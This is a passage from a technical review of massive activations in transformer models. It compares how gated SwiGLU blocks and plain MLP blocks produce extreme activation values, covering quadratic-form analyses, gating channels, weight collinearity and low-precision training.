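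Shangwen Sun et al. report one result per design and no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the variation between seeds is unknown. They also do not state whether they matched the number of parameters. At an inner width of 11,008, a SwiGLU block has about 135 million weights, while a plain block, which lacks the gate matrix, has about 90 million. The plain block would need an inner width of 16,512 to match. A linear layer from 4,096 channels to 4,096 has only about 17 million weights, so over 32 layers the linear version would have 3.8 billion fewer parameters than the baseline. This difference may contribute to its poor perplexity and smaller activations.

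The amount of training is also uncertain. The appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, which is a tenth of the stated budget. If all versions had the same schedule, the comparison is still fair, but it may describe models early in training. Because the baseline's largest activation halved when training doubled, the gap between SwiGLU and GELU could be different in a fully trained model.

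Finally, the experiment covers one model size and one plain activation function. ReLU and squared ReLU might behave differently from GELU.

### Spikes in GPT-nano

Shvetsov and colleagues provide evidence on ReLU and squared ReLU, but from a much smaller model and a different point within it. Their GPT-nano has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and plain MLP blocks throughout. They trained it on FineWeb, a public web dataset, in 23 configurations that varied the activation function, the normalisation and the share of activations kept.

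In each layer they recorded the range of the down-projection input, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The smallest value is at or near zero, so the range is nearly equal to the largest value. The table shows the first five layers and, for squared ReLU, includes three runs that differ only in the random seed.

| Layer | ReLU | GELU | Squared ReLU, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
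| 1 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 108.5 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 1,055.0 | 248.7 | 178.3 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 28.5 | 260.9 | 96.3 | 164.5 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 49.8 | 131.3 | 59.4 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 65.3 | 24.5 | 32.0 |

With ReLU and GELU, the second and third layers have moderately larger ranges than their neighbours. With squared ReLU, the second layer's range is 4 to 25 times larger than with ReLU or GELU. An MLP block without a gate can therefore produce down-projection input spikes above 1,000, but only with an activation function that enlarges large inputs.

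Chance also had a large effect across the three runs. The second layer's range was 1,055 in one run and 178 in another, though the models had the same architecture and settings. Squared ReLU probably exaggerates this variation, because squaring magnifies differences in its input, and massive activations in the hidden state may vary less. Even so, the variation is a reason not to read much into a 12% difference between single runs.

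Shvetsov and colleagues also examined six pretrained models. In GPT-2 and BERT-base, which have plain blocks, the largest range in any layer was 9 to 12 times the median over all layers. Yang and colleagues found no spikes at this point in other plain models, but the two results need not conflict, because Shvetsov and colleagues only compared layers within the same model.

In the 21 October 2026 version of their paper, Shvetsov and colleagues present their result as a correction. They describe spiking as general "rather than a SwiGLU-specific artifact" and attribute the view that it is specific to SwiGLU to Shangwen Sun et al. (2026). This misrepresents the earlier study, in which Sun et al. tested GELU and concluded that SwiGLU was not required.

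The two studies agree that a gate is not necessary. Shangwen Sun et al. have the more direct evidence, since they tested a model with 7 billion parameters and measured the massive activations themselves. The GPT-nano study also found early-layer spikes inside plain blocks with several other activation functions. Neither study can show that all transformer language models spike. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2, although they did not examine its down-projection inputs.

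### Massive activations outside language models

Image models offer another test because many have no gate and some have no attention. A vision transformer processes patches of an image as tokens, and its standard feed-forward block is a plain MLP with GELU. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) examined three vision transformers of the same size class, ViT-L, trained differently. CLIP learns to match images with captions, DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches.

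CLIP and DINOv2 had massive activations, fewer than four per image, in fixed channels but at varying patches. They appeared only in the later layers, whereas in most language models they appear in the early layers. MAE had none, although its channel 927 was large at every patch, which resembles an outlier feature more than a massive activation. The training method can therefore determine whether massive activations form in models of very similar design.

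In CLIP, setting the two largest massive activations to zero significantly reduced the model's accuracy at classifying images, while replacing them with their average values made almost no difference. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) also examined a larger DINOv2 model with four registers, which are extra learnable tokens that do not correspond to any patch. Its massive activations occurred at only one register.

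In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for massive activations in a wider range of networks. They trained a multilayer perceptron with residual connections on handwritten digits, the convolutional network ResNet18 on small photographs, two small vision transformers on photographs, and a small GPT on Shakespeare. They also studied a Pythia language model with 160 million parameters. None of these networks has a gated block in its standard form.

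Fahradyan and colleagues report massive activations in all of these models and connect the activations with resistance to adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to mislead a network. The multilayer perceptron has no attention, so its massive activations cannot have arisen to support attention sinks. Massive activations emerged in early layers of the GPT, Pythia and vision transformer models. In ResNet18, they had no clear starting point and grew with each layer.

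To test whether the networks use these values, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest to zero in three of the models. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations.

| Network | Values zeroed | Intact | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT Tiny) | 4 | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |
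| Small GPT | 4 | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |

The damage is clear in all three models, including both language models without gates. In contrast, most of the ungated models that Owen and colleagues studied lost little when their massive activations disappeared. Massive activations can therefore matter in models without gates, though the two studies used different models, procedures and measures of damage.

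The evidence that these networks have massive activations in the original sense is weaker. Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the sum of the three largest activations, which shows that some values grow but not how far they exceed the median. Shvetsov and colleagues profiled a pretrained ResNet-18 and three other image models, including two with attention, and found no layer whose range exceeded four times the median over layers. The two findings on ResNet-18 can both be correct, because the values that Fahradyan and colleagues followed build up gradually from layer to layer, which does not require any single layer to have an unusually wide range.

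The build-up of massive activations seems to require residual connections. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed them, large values still emerged in early layers but mostly did not persist through the rest of the network.

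## How a gated block produces a massive activation

When Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) replaced SwiGLU blocks with plain GELU blocks, the largest activation hardly changed. But the two kinds of block may produce it differently. The most detailed explanations of massive activations in gated models depend on multiplying two projections, which a plain block does not do.

### The life cycle

To find where massive activations begin, Shangwen Sun et al. recorded the three largest channels of the hidden state after every block, and the output of each block before the model adds it to the hidden state. They examined seven Llama and Qwen models, all gated. In each model, spike tokens start out no larger than other tokens. Then one or two early blocks, the step-up blocks, output extreme values in the spike channels. Near the end of the model, one or more step-down blocks output values of about the same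 size with the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations.

The table gives the block numbers for five of the models. Odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
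| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Between the two stages, the residual sum carries the values forward almost unchanged, because each intermediate block typically adds 100 to 1,000 times less to a spike channel than the channel already holds.

All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks, but some step-down blocks are attention blocks. In Qwen3 14B, the only step-down block is the attention block of the last layer. A model can therefore remove a massive activation without a gated block, so the question of whether massive activations depend on gating is about the step-up blocks.

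A step-up block has to produce the large value itself, because RMSNorm (before the learned gain) limits every entry of the block's input to at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, the limit is 64. The block has to turn an input of this size into an output in the thousands.

### The output as a quadratic form

Shangwen Sun et al. explain this amplification by rewriting the output of the gated block. Let $h$ be the normalised input, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Each pair of rows produces one entry of the vector that enters the down-projection:

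$$z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$$

Such a pair, together with column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, is a neuron. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of them in each feed-forward block.

The next step removes SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, from the formula. Shangwen Sun et al. ran 1,024 sentences of web text through Llama 2 7B and compared the vector $W_{\text{gate}}h$ before and after SiLU. For spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, its direction and length stayed largely the same. They therefore replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ for these tokens, which makes $z_i$ a product of two dot products:

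$$z_i \approx (g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h) = h^\top g_i u_i^\top h$$

The down-projection adds these products up with its own weights. For output channel $k$, with $D_{ki}$ as the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ in row $k$ and column $i$, the result is

$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\, h^\top g_i u_i^\top h = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Each output channel thus has its own matrix $U_k$, which depends only on the weights. Because $h^\top U_k h$ is a single number, transposing it changes nothing, and the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$ gives the same output:

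$$F(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k h$$

The expression is quadratic, so doubling $h$ would quadruple the output. But normalisation fixes the length of $h$, so tokens can differ only in direction. The size of the output therefore depends on how strongly each $S_k$ amplifies particular directions.

Shangwen Sun et al. measured the size of $U_k$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama 2 7B, the spike channels have much larger norms than the others, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks. The same pattern appears in other Llama models. In Llama 3 8B, the channels with exceptional norms are the spike channels, 788, 1384 and 4062.

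### One trigger direction

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of length one, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ that gives the amplification in that direction. The output then splits into a sum over these directions:

$$h^\top S_k h = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot h)^2$$

In Llama 2 7B, each spike channel has one eigenvalue that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is enough. No eigenvalue stands out for ordinary channels. Shangwen Sun et al. also found that the spike channels have nearly the same main eigenvector $s_\star$, which is the trigger direction of the block.

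The size of the output follows from the angle $\theta$ between the input and the trigger direction. RMSNorm gives $h$ a root mean square of 1 and hence a length of $\sqrt{d}$, if one folds the learned gain into the weight matrices. The eigenvector has length 1, so $s_\star\cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. Squaring gives

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

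The last line of the published derivation instead has $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, without the square. This must be a misprint, since the line before it contains the squared dot product. With 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.5, the correct output is 1,024 times the eigenvalue, but the printed formula gives 32 times. If a token's cosine is 0.05 instead of 0.5, its output is a hundredth as large under the correct formula, but a tenth as large under the printed one.

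For a randomly chosen direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned token produces an output $d$ times as large, so even a modest eigenvalue can produce a massive activation. To produce the value of 2,622 that Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) found in LLaMA2-7B, a block needs an eigenvalue of at least 0.64.

The formula accounts for several features of massive activations. They occur in few channels because few matrices $S_k$ have a dominant eigenvalue. They occur at few tokens because the output falls with the square of the cosine, and most tokens are nearly perpendicular to the trigger direction. The spike channels fire together because they share this direction. The ratio between two of them is also fixed, since the angle cancels:

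$$\frac{F(h)_k}{F(h)_l} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

This can be checked quickly against the measurements of Mingjie Sun et al. (2024). In their LLaMA2-7B example, the four massive activations (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) sit in two channels at two tokens. If the two largest values belong to one token, the ratio between the channels is 1.69 at that token and 1.68 at the other. If the largest value instead shares its token with the third-largest, the ratios are 3.27 and 3.24. In both cases, the two ratios agree to within about 1%.

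### The neurons behind the trigger direction

The large eigenvalues come from a few neurons. Shangwen Sun et al. found unusually large down-projection entries $D_{ki}$ in the spike channels, and the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ pointed in almost the same direction.

A single neuron is enough to see why collinearity matters. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between $g_i$ and $u_i$. The neuron's contribution to $S_k$ has only two non-zero eigenvalues at most:

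$$D_{ki}\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\,\frac{\rho+1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{ki}\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\,\frac{\rho-1}{2}$$

If the two rows are perpendicular, $\rho$ is 0 and the eigenvalues are equal in size with opposite signs, so the neuron amplifies one direction positively and another negatively. If the rows are parallel, $\rho$ is 1, the second eigenvalue is 0 and the first is twice as large as in the perpendicular case. Collinear rows therefore produce the single dominant eigenvalue seen in the measurements.

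The spike channels also share a trigger direction because of this neuron, which sends its value $z_i$ to every output channel through column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the same for every channel, and only the weight $D_{ki}$ differs. If one neuron dominates, the ratios between the spike channels' values equal the ratios between the entries in its column.

### A single gating channel

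Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the step that removes SiLU. They fed random five-token sequences to six gated models and again compared $W_{\text{gate}}h$ before and after SiLU, at the first token of each sequence. If SiLU hardly changed the vector, the cosine between the two versions and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1.

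| Model | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds approximately only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model for which Shangwen Sun et al. derived it. A slightly looser threshold might also include the DeepSeek model, but the assumption clearly fails in the two Qwen models, including QwQ-32B.

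Mao and colleagues instead start from the input of the step-up block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels, the step-up block is the feed-forward block of the second layer. In one five-token sequence, input channel 894 of the first token had a value of 8.807, while every other channel of that token stayed below 2 in magnitude. In the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.763 and 1.029. Only the first token developed a massive activation. Mao and colleagues call such a channel the massive activation gating channel. Random inputs also produced massive activations when their largest value was in channel 894.

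To explain this, they ask what a gated block does when one input channel becomes very large. Let $i$ now stand for the input channel, $x$ for its value and $\bar h$ for the rest of the input:

$$h(x) = x\,e_i + \bar h$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in channel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. For neuron $j$, the two projections are

$$g_j\cdot h(x) = x\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ji} + \text{constant}, \qquad u_j\cdot h(x) = x\,(W_{\text{up}})_{ji} + \text{constant}$$

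As $x$ grows, the constants cease to matter. If the gate weight $(W_{\text{gate}})_{ji}$ is positive, the input to SiLU becomes large and positive, and SiLU passes it on almost unchanged. If the gate weight is negative, SiLU returns nearly zero and shuts the neuron off. Dividing the output by $x^2$ and letting $x$ go to infinity gives the theorem of Mao and colleagues:

$$\frac{F(h(x))}{x^2} \;\to\; \sum_{j:\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ji}>0} (W_{\text{gate}})_{ji}\,(W_{\text{up}})_{ji}\; w_j$$

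The output grows with the square of the channel's value $x$, and its direction is a fixed linear combination of the vectors $w_j$, where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. If $x$ goes to minus infinity instead, the sum runs over the neurons with negative gate weights.

The output looks like a massive activation only if the mixture has a few very large entries. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it does, because one neuron dominates. Mao and colleagues rewrote the sum using columns scaled to length 1 and compared the squared coefficients. For input channel 894, column 1417, one of 8,192, accounts for 99.98% of the total. None of the other 2,047 input channels concentrated its effect so strongly on one column. Column 1417 has a few very large entries, which fall in the spike channels, and it points in nearly the same direction as the full mixture (the sine of the angle between them is 0.0055).

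This model's massive activations reach about 400. If the quadratic term accounts for all of this, its coefficient is about 5 (400 divided by the square of 8.8). The first token's value in channel 894 was 8.6 times the next highest token's, and squaring increases that ratio to about 73. The limit is only a rough guide for ordinary tokens, because their values are too small for it to apply.

Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in each of the other models. In the table, layer numbers start at 1, but channel and column numbers start at 0.

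| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign | Dominant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 |

Where several columns dominate, they have similar shapes and are large in the same output channels, so adding them preserves the pattern.

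The evidence for a single channel is weaker in these models than in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Mao and colleagues identified the gating channel as the one where the inputs of the first and second tokens differ most, but this rule selects exactly one channel in any model. They acknowledge that a few models spread the effect over several channels or columns. They also count an output as massive if it exceeds 100 and is more than 10 times the median, which is a much looser criterion than the 2024 threshold.

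### What separates the two explanations

The two explanations are more similar than the dispute over SiLU suggests. In both, the output grows quadratically because the gated block multiplies two projections of the same input. In both, the pattern of spike channels also comes from the weights, particularly from a few columns of the down-projection.

The test with SiLU covers the whole vector $W_{\text{gate}}h$, which has thousands of entries. SiLU shrinks this vector greatly if most of its large entries are negative, as seems to be the case in the Qwen models. But the few neurons that produce the spike can have large positive gate values, which SiLU leaves almost unchanged. Low numbers in the test therefore mean that SiLU can't be replaced with the identity for the entire block, but they don't rule out quadratic growth in those few neurons. The theorem of Mao and colleagues derives quadratic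 growth without that assumption.

Dropping the assumption changes the role of the input's sign. The expression $\lambda_k(s_\star\cdot h)^2$ has the same value for $h$ and $-h$, so taken literally it predicts a massive activation for both. In the theorem, reversing the sign selects a different set of neurons, which fits the observation that each model's gating channel has to be large in one direction.

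The two descriptions differ more substantially in whether the trigger is a general direction or a single channel. If the trigger direction $s_\star$ pointed exactly along channel $i$, then $s_\star\cdot h$ would equal $x$, and the quadratic formula would reduce to $\lambda_k x^2$. The gating channel would then be a special case of the trigger direction. The learned gain of RMSNorm complicates the comparison because Mao and colleagues count it as part of the input, while Shangwen Sun et al. count it as part of the weights. A channel with a large gain stands out more when the gain is counted as part of the input. Computing how much of the trigger direction of LLaMA-2-7B lies in channel 310 would show how closely the two descriptions match.

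One experiment suggests that the trigger involves more than this single channel. Mao and colleagues fed ten sentences to LLaMA-3.2-1B, overwrote channel 894 of the first token at the input of the step-up block, and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. At the channel's original value of about 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention. Its share stayed near 89% for all values down to −2.5 and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below.

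If the massive activation depended on channel 894 alone, setting the channel to zero should have removed it and probably much of the attention sink. The other channels together may still point the token towards the trigger direction, or the sink may survive with a much smaller spike. Mao and colleagues report that massive activations were present when the channel's value was +25 and absent when it was −25. Measuring their size with the channel near zero would distinguish between these possibilities.

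### How gate and up weights become aligned

Training can make gate and up rows collinear. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a model with the Llama 2 7B architecture trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format. The training loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens, while a run in a 16-bit format remained stable. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens.

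Fishman and colleagues traced the divergence to spikes at the input of the down-projection. When they kept this input in higher precision, FP8 training converged. They also tracked the gate and up rows of one neuron that produced such spikes. The correlation between the rows was minimal after 8 billion tokens, rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion, and was high at 330 billion. The norms of the rows also grew over the same period.

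They offer a theorem to explain the alignment. It assumes that training includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. It also assumes that for every training input, the gate's sigmoid is so far open or closed that its slope is nearly zero. Under these conditions, the two rows $g$ and $u$ of a neuron satisfy

$$u = A\,g, \qquad g = A\,u, \qquad A = \sum_n c_n\, x_n x_n^\top$$

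Here $x_n$ is the neuron's input for training example $n$, and $c_n$ measures how sensitive the loss on that example is to the neuron's output. Substituting one equation into the other gives $A^2 g = g$ and $A^2 u = u$. Fishman and colleagues infer that both rows are eigenvectors of $A$ with the same eigenvalue, 1 or −1, and therefore that $g = u$ or $g = -u$.

This inference needs a further condition, because if $A$ has both eigenvalues, with eigenvectors $a$ and $b$, then $g = a + b$ and $u = a - b$ also satisfy the equations and need not be parallel. For example, a neuron that has to multiply two different input channels works best with one row for each channel, and those rows are perpendicular.

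The assumption about the sigmoid is also hard to verify from the reported figures. In the neuron that produced the spikes, the gate's input exceeded 1 in magnitude for about 99% of tokens, but at 1 the sigmoid's slope is still 0.20, close to its maximum of 0.25. The theorem shows how a weight penalty can favour alignment, but the measured rise in correlation is stronger evidence that alignment happens.

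Alignment alone cannot account for arbitrarily large spikes. The eigenvalues of a single neuron show that turning its gate and up-projection rows from perpendicular to parallel, with their lengths fixed, at most doubles the largest possible product. Alignment also makes large products easier to reach, because when the rows are aligned, an input that opens the gate has a large up-projection too. Lengthening the rows can increase the product without limit, and doubling both lengths quadruples it. Fishman and colleagues likewise attribute the spikes to both alignment and longer rows.

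Massive activations can appear without the late jump in alignment. The SwiGLU baseline of Shangwen Sun et al. had a largest activation of 3,818 after at most 100 billion tokens, fewer than the FP8 run had trained on when its correlation jumped. The spikes in the FP8 run were also inside the feed-forward block, not in the hidden state. The rows may align earlier in other neurons or with other training settings.

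In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked the average cosine between gate and up rows across whole layers while training models in a 4-bit format. It rose steadily, without the sudden jump that Fishman and colleagues had seen in one neuron. It was higher in a Qwen model with softmax attention than in a model with linear attention. Dong and colleagues suggest that smaller activations from linear attention leave the SwiGLU block less to amplify. Since both models use SwiGLU, the gate alone does not determine how closely the rows align.

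### Changing the gate or its weights

If quadratic growth and collinear rows cause the spikes, changing either should make them smaller. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss, based on the idea that extreme outliers come from collinear weight matrices. This term reduced the outliers from over 10,000 to below 20, and the models could then train entirely in FP8.

Fishman and colleagues' Smooth-SwiGLU scales each entry of the product before rounding it to 8 bits and undoes the scaling after the down-projection. This prevents the spikes from disrupting FP8 training. But it leaves the block's mathematical function unchanged, so it does not test whether the quadratic growth causes the spikes.

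Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, changed the function itself. A SwiGLU neuron with two equal projections $x$ returns about $x^2$ when $x$ is large and positive. PowLU replaces this, for positive $x$, with

$$\mathrm{PowLU}(x) = x\cdot x^{\,m/(\sqrt{x}+1)}\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$$

They set $m$ to 3. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as $x$ increases, so the growth becomes almost linear.

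| Projection $x$ | SwiGLU | PowLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 351 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,887 |

Jiang and colleagues trained models with 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters. Both performed about as well as their SwiGLU counterparts on standard tests. After 400 billion tokens, the values in the smaller model's feed-forward layers had fewer extreme outliers than with SwiGLU. This supports quadratic growth as a cause of spikes inside the block, but does not show how much smaller the massive activations in the hidden state became.

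Other work on low-precision training compares gated blocks with plain ones, though it measures stability instead of massive activations. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), models with layer normalisation diverged much more often with SwiGLU than with GELU, and SwiGLU also destabilised training at high precision. SwiGLU became more stable without layer normalisation, so the gate acts together with the normalisation around it. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that gated blocks in general amplify outliers, as do pre-norm layers.

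The original GLU is a more direct test of quadratic growth because it keeps the multiplication but replaces SiLU with a sigmoid. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the product can grow only in proportion to the input. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), the outliers at the end of training were significantly smaller with GLU than with SwiGLU, but they still reached about 1,300. Quadratic growth makes large values easier to produce, but a gated model can exceed 1,000 without it.

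## How a plain MLP block produces a massive activation

Without a gate, the amplification has to come from the two weight matrices, unless the activation function squares its input. A plain block can produce a very large value if a token's vector aligns with certain rows of the up-projection and the down-projection then adds up the resulting activations.

### Large values from the up-projection

Shvetsov and colleagues compared the inputs to each weight matrix of GPT-nano, their small ungated model, averaging the smallest and largest values over all 23 training runs. In layers 1 to 4, where the spikes occur, the inputs to the up-projection ranged from −4.9 to 5.3, while the inputs to the down-projection reached 42. Only the up-projection and the activation function lie between these two points. ReLU returns a positive number unchanged, so when the down-projection input is 42.2, as in layer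 2 of the ReLU run, the up-projection must have produced that value.

Unusually large weights do not explain these values. The up-projection weights had a standard deviation of 0.166 in the spike layers and 0.162 in the whole model. The largest down-projection weight was smaller in the spike layers (2.3) than overall (2.9). Shvetsov and colleagues infer that a few tokens align with particular rows of the up-projection, but they did not measure the angles between them.

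GPT-nano has 768 channels, so a normalised input has a length of about 27.7 before the learned gain. An up-projection row with weights of typical size has a length of about 4.6. For their dot product to reach 42, the cosine between them must be roughly 0.33. That is well short of perfect alignment (a cosine of 1), but about nine times the typical cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions (0.036).

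The inputs to the attention matrices were symmetric and stayed within about ±19, which suggests that attention does not produce the large values itself. Attention could still turn a token's vector towards the relevant rows before the MLP block.

Shvetsov and colleagues also describe a negative weight drift, which affects how far the spikes stand out. Early in training, the loss gradient at an active ReLU neuron is positive on average. If the inputs to that neuron are also positive, gradient descent lowers its weights, and more of the values entering the activation function become negative. In the ReLU version of GPT-nano, 89% of these values were negative, so ReLU set them to zero. A value of 42 stands out in a vector of mostly zeros. The median of that vector is zero, so the ratio of its largest entry to its median is undefined.

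The drift cannot produce the 42, because it pushes values down. In a transformer, the argument for the drift applies to the down-projection, whose inputs come from an activation function, but the spikes come from the up-projection, whose inputs have both signs.

### Squared ReLU and clipping

Squared ReLU gives a plain block the quadratic growth of a gated one. For any number $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\cdot x$$

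The right-hand side is a gated neuron with ReLU as its activation function and identical gate and up rows. In a SwiGLU block, training has to make these rows collinear. With squared ReLU, they are the same row from the start. If $u_j$ is row $j$ of the up-projection and $D_{kj}$ the down-projection weight from neuron $j$ to channel $k$, the block's output is

$$F(h)_k = \sum_{j:\,u_j\cdot h>0} D_{kj}\,(u_j\cdot h)^2$$

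This is quadratic in the input, without a gate and without the approximation that SwiGLU requires.

GPT-nano's spikes show the effect of squaring. The table gives the largest down-projection input in layer 2, the implied value before the activation function, and the model's loss on held-out text. Clipping replaces every squared value above a limit with the limit.

| Activation function | Largest input to down-projection | Value before activation (calculated) | Test loss |
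|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.290 |
| GELU | 42.7 | 42.7 | 3.260 |
| Squared ReLU, run 1 | 1,055.0 | 32.5 | 3.251 |
| Squared ReLU, run 2 | 248.7 | 15.8 | 3.233 |
| Squared ReLU, run 3 | 178.3 | 13.4 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, clipped at 50 | 50.0 | at least 7.1 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, clipped at 15 | 15.0 | at least 3.9 | 3.242 |

The up-projection produced smaller values in the three squared-ReLU runs than in the ReLU run, but squaring made them larger than the ReLU run's. Squaring also magnified the differences between runs, from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 5.9.

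Clipping at 50 removed the spikes without clearly increasing the loss. The clipped model reached a loss of 3.236 with negligible variation across three random seeds, whereas the unclipped runs ranged from 3.233 to 3.251. Among the unclipped runs, the one with the largest spike had the highest loss, but the one with the second-largest spike had the lowest. Shvetsov and colleagues therefore conclude that the amplified spikes are not always harmful.

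Most of the benefit of squaring ReLU must come from ordinary values. When squared ReLU was clipped at 15, no value in any layer could be as large as the ReLU model's maximum of 67.5, yet the loss was still much lower than with ReLU. This is evidence, at least for the most extreme values, against the suggestion that squared ReLU may improve language models by enlarging the activations of a few important tokens, which could sharpen attention.

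Clipping mattered more in MaxViT, a vision model that combines attention with convolutions. Replacing ReLU with squared ReLU lowered its accuracy from 69.6% to 62.4%, and clipping at 50 raised it to 69.3%. Squaring GELU lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 60.7%, and clipping raised it to 69.6%.

These experiments concern spikes in the input to the down-projection. Shvetsov and colleagues did not report how clipping changed the hidden state, where many clipped values could still add up to a massive activation.

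### Collinear weight matrices

To explain a massive activation in the hidden state, one also has to consider the down-projection. *TWEO* does this by leaving out the activation function at first, which reduces the block to two matrices in a row:

$$F(h) \approx W_{\text{down}}\,W_{\text{up}}\,h$$

The singular value decomposition splits the up-projection into separate channels of amplification. For each $i$, the matrix reads the input along a direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a singular value $s_i$, and writes it along a direction $u_i$ in the wider inner vector. Both directions have length 1. If $w_k$ is the row of the down-projection that produces output channel $k$, then

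$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i s_i\,(w_k\cdot u_i)\,(v_i\cdot h)$$

A term becomes very large when its three factors are all large: the up-projection strongly amplifies the direction, the down-projection row aligns with $u_i$, and the token aligns with $v_i$, the trigger direction. Neither matrix has to look unusual by itself.

*TWEO* tests the formula on a vision transformer with GELU blocks, in the first MLP layer that produces an extreme outlier. The outlier was 880. For the strongest singular direction alone, the three factors were 18.189, −9.1847 and −5.6165, which multiply to 938. Including GELU in the calculation gave 884, within 0.5% of the actual value.

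The close match means that one singular direction out of several hundred accounts for nearly the whole outlier and that GELU changes little. This depends on the weights, whereas the formula summed over all the singular directions would reproduce the product of the two matrices for any weights.

GELU removed only 6% of the outlier. It suppresses every neuron with a clearly negative input, so it would have removed about half if positive and negative inputs had contributed equally. Nearly all of the outlier therefore passed through neurons with positive inputs.

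The same figures show how the linear formula can fail. If the token pointed the opposite way along the trigger direction, the formula would wrongly predict an extreme outlier of −938. Because GELU satisfies $\mathrm{GELU}(-z) = \mathrm{GELU}(z) - z$, the actual output would be 884 − 938, or about −54.

*TWEO* acknowledges such false positives and attributes them to the missing activation function. It says the formula "almost always" reproduces the extreme outliers that do occur, but gives no count of outliers, layers or models. Collinearity may therefore be common among outliers, but it does not guarantee one, and the share of false positives is unknown. *TWEO* dismisses them as unimportant to its question about the root cause, but they matter for prediction because anyone searching a model's weights for future spikes would find aligned directions that never produce any.

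*TWEO*'s training method adds a loss term that penalises large entries in the hidden state after each layer, wherever they come from. It would therefore also reduce outliers that collinearity didn't cause, so its success is not evidence for collinearity either.

### Removing the aligned directions

In *Colinearity Decay*, Tong, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test by changing the weights themselves in vision transformers with plain blocks. The paper shares two authors with *TWEO*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

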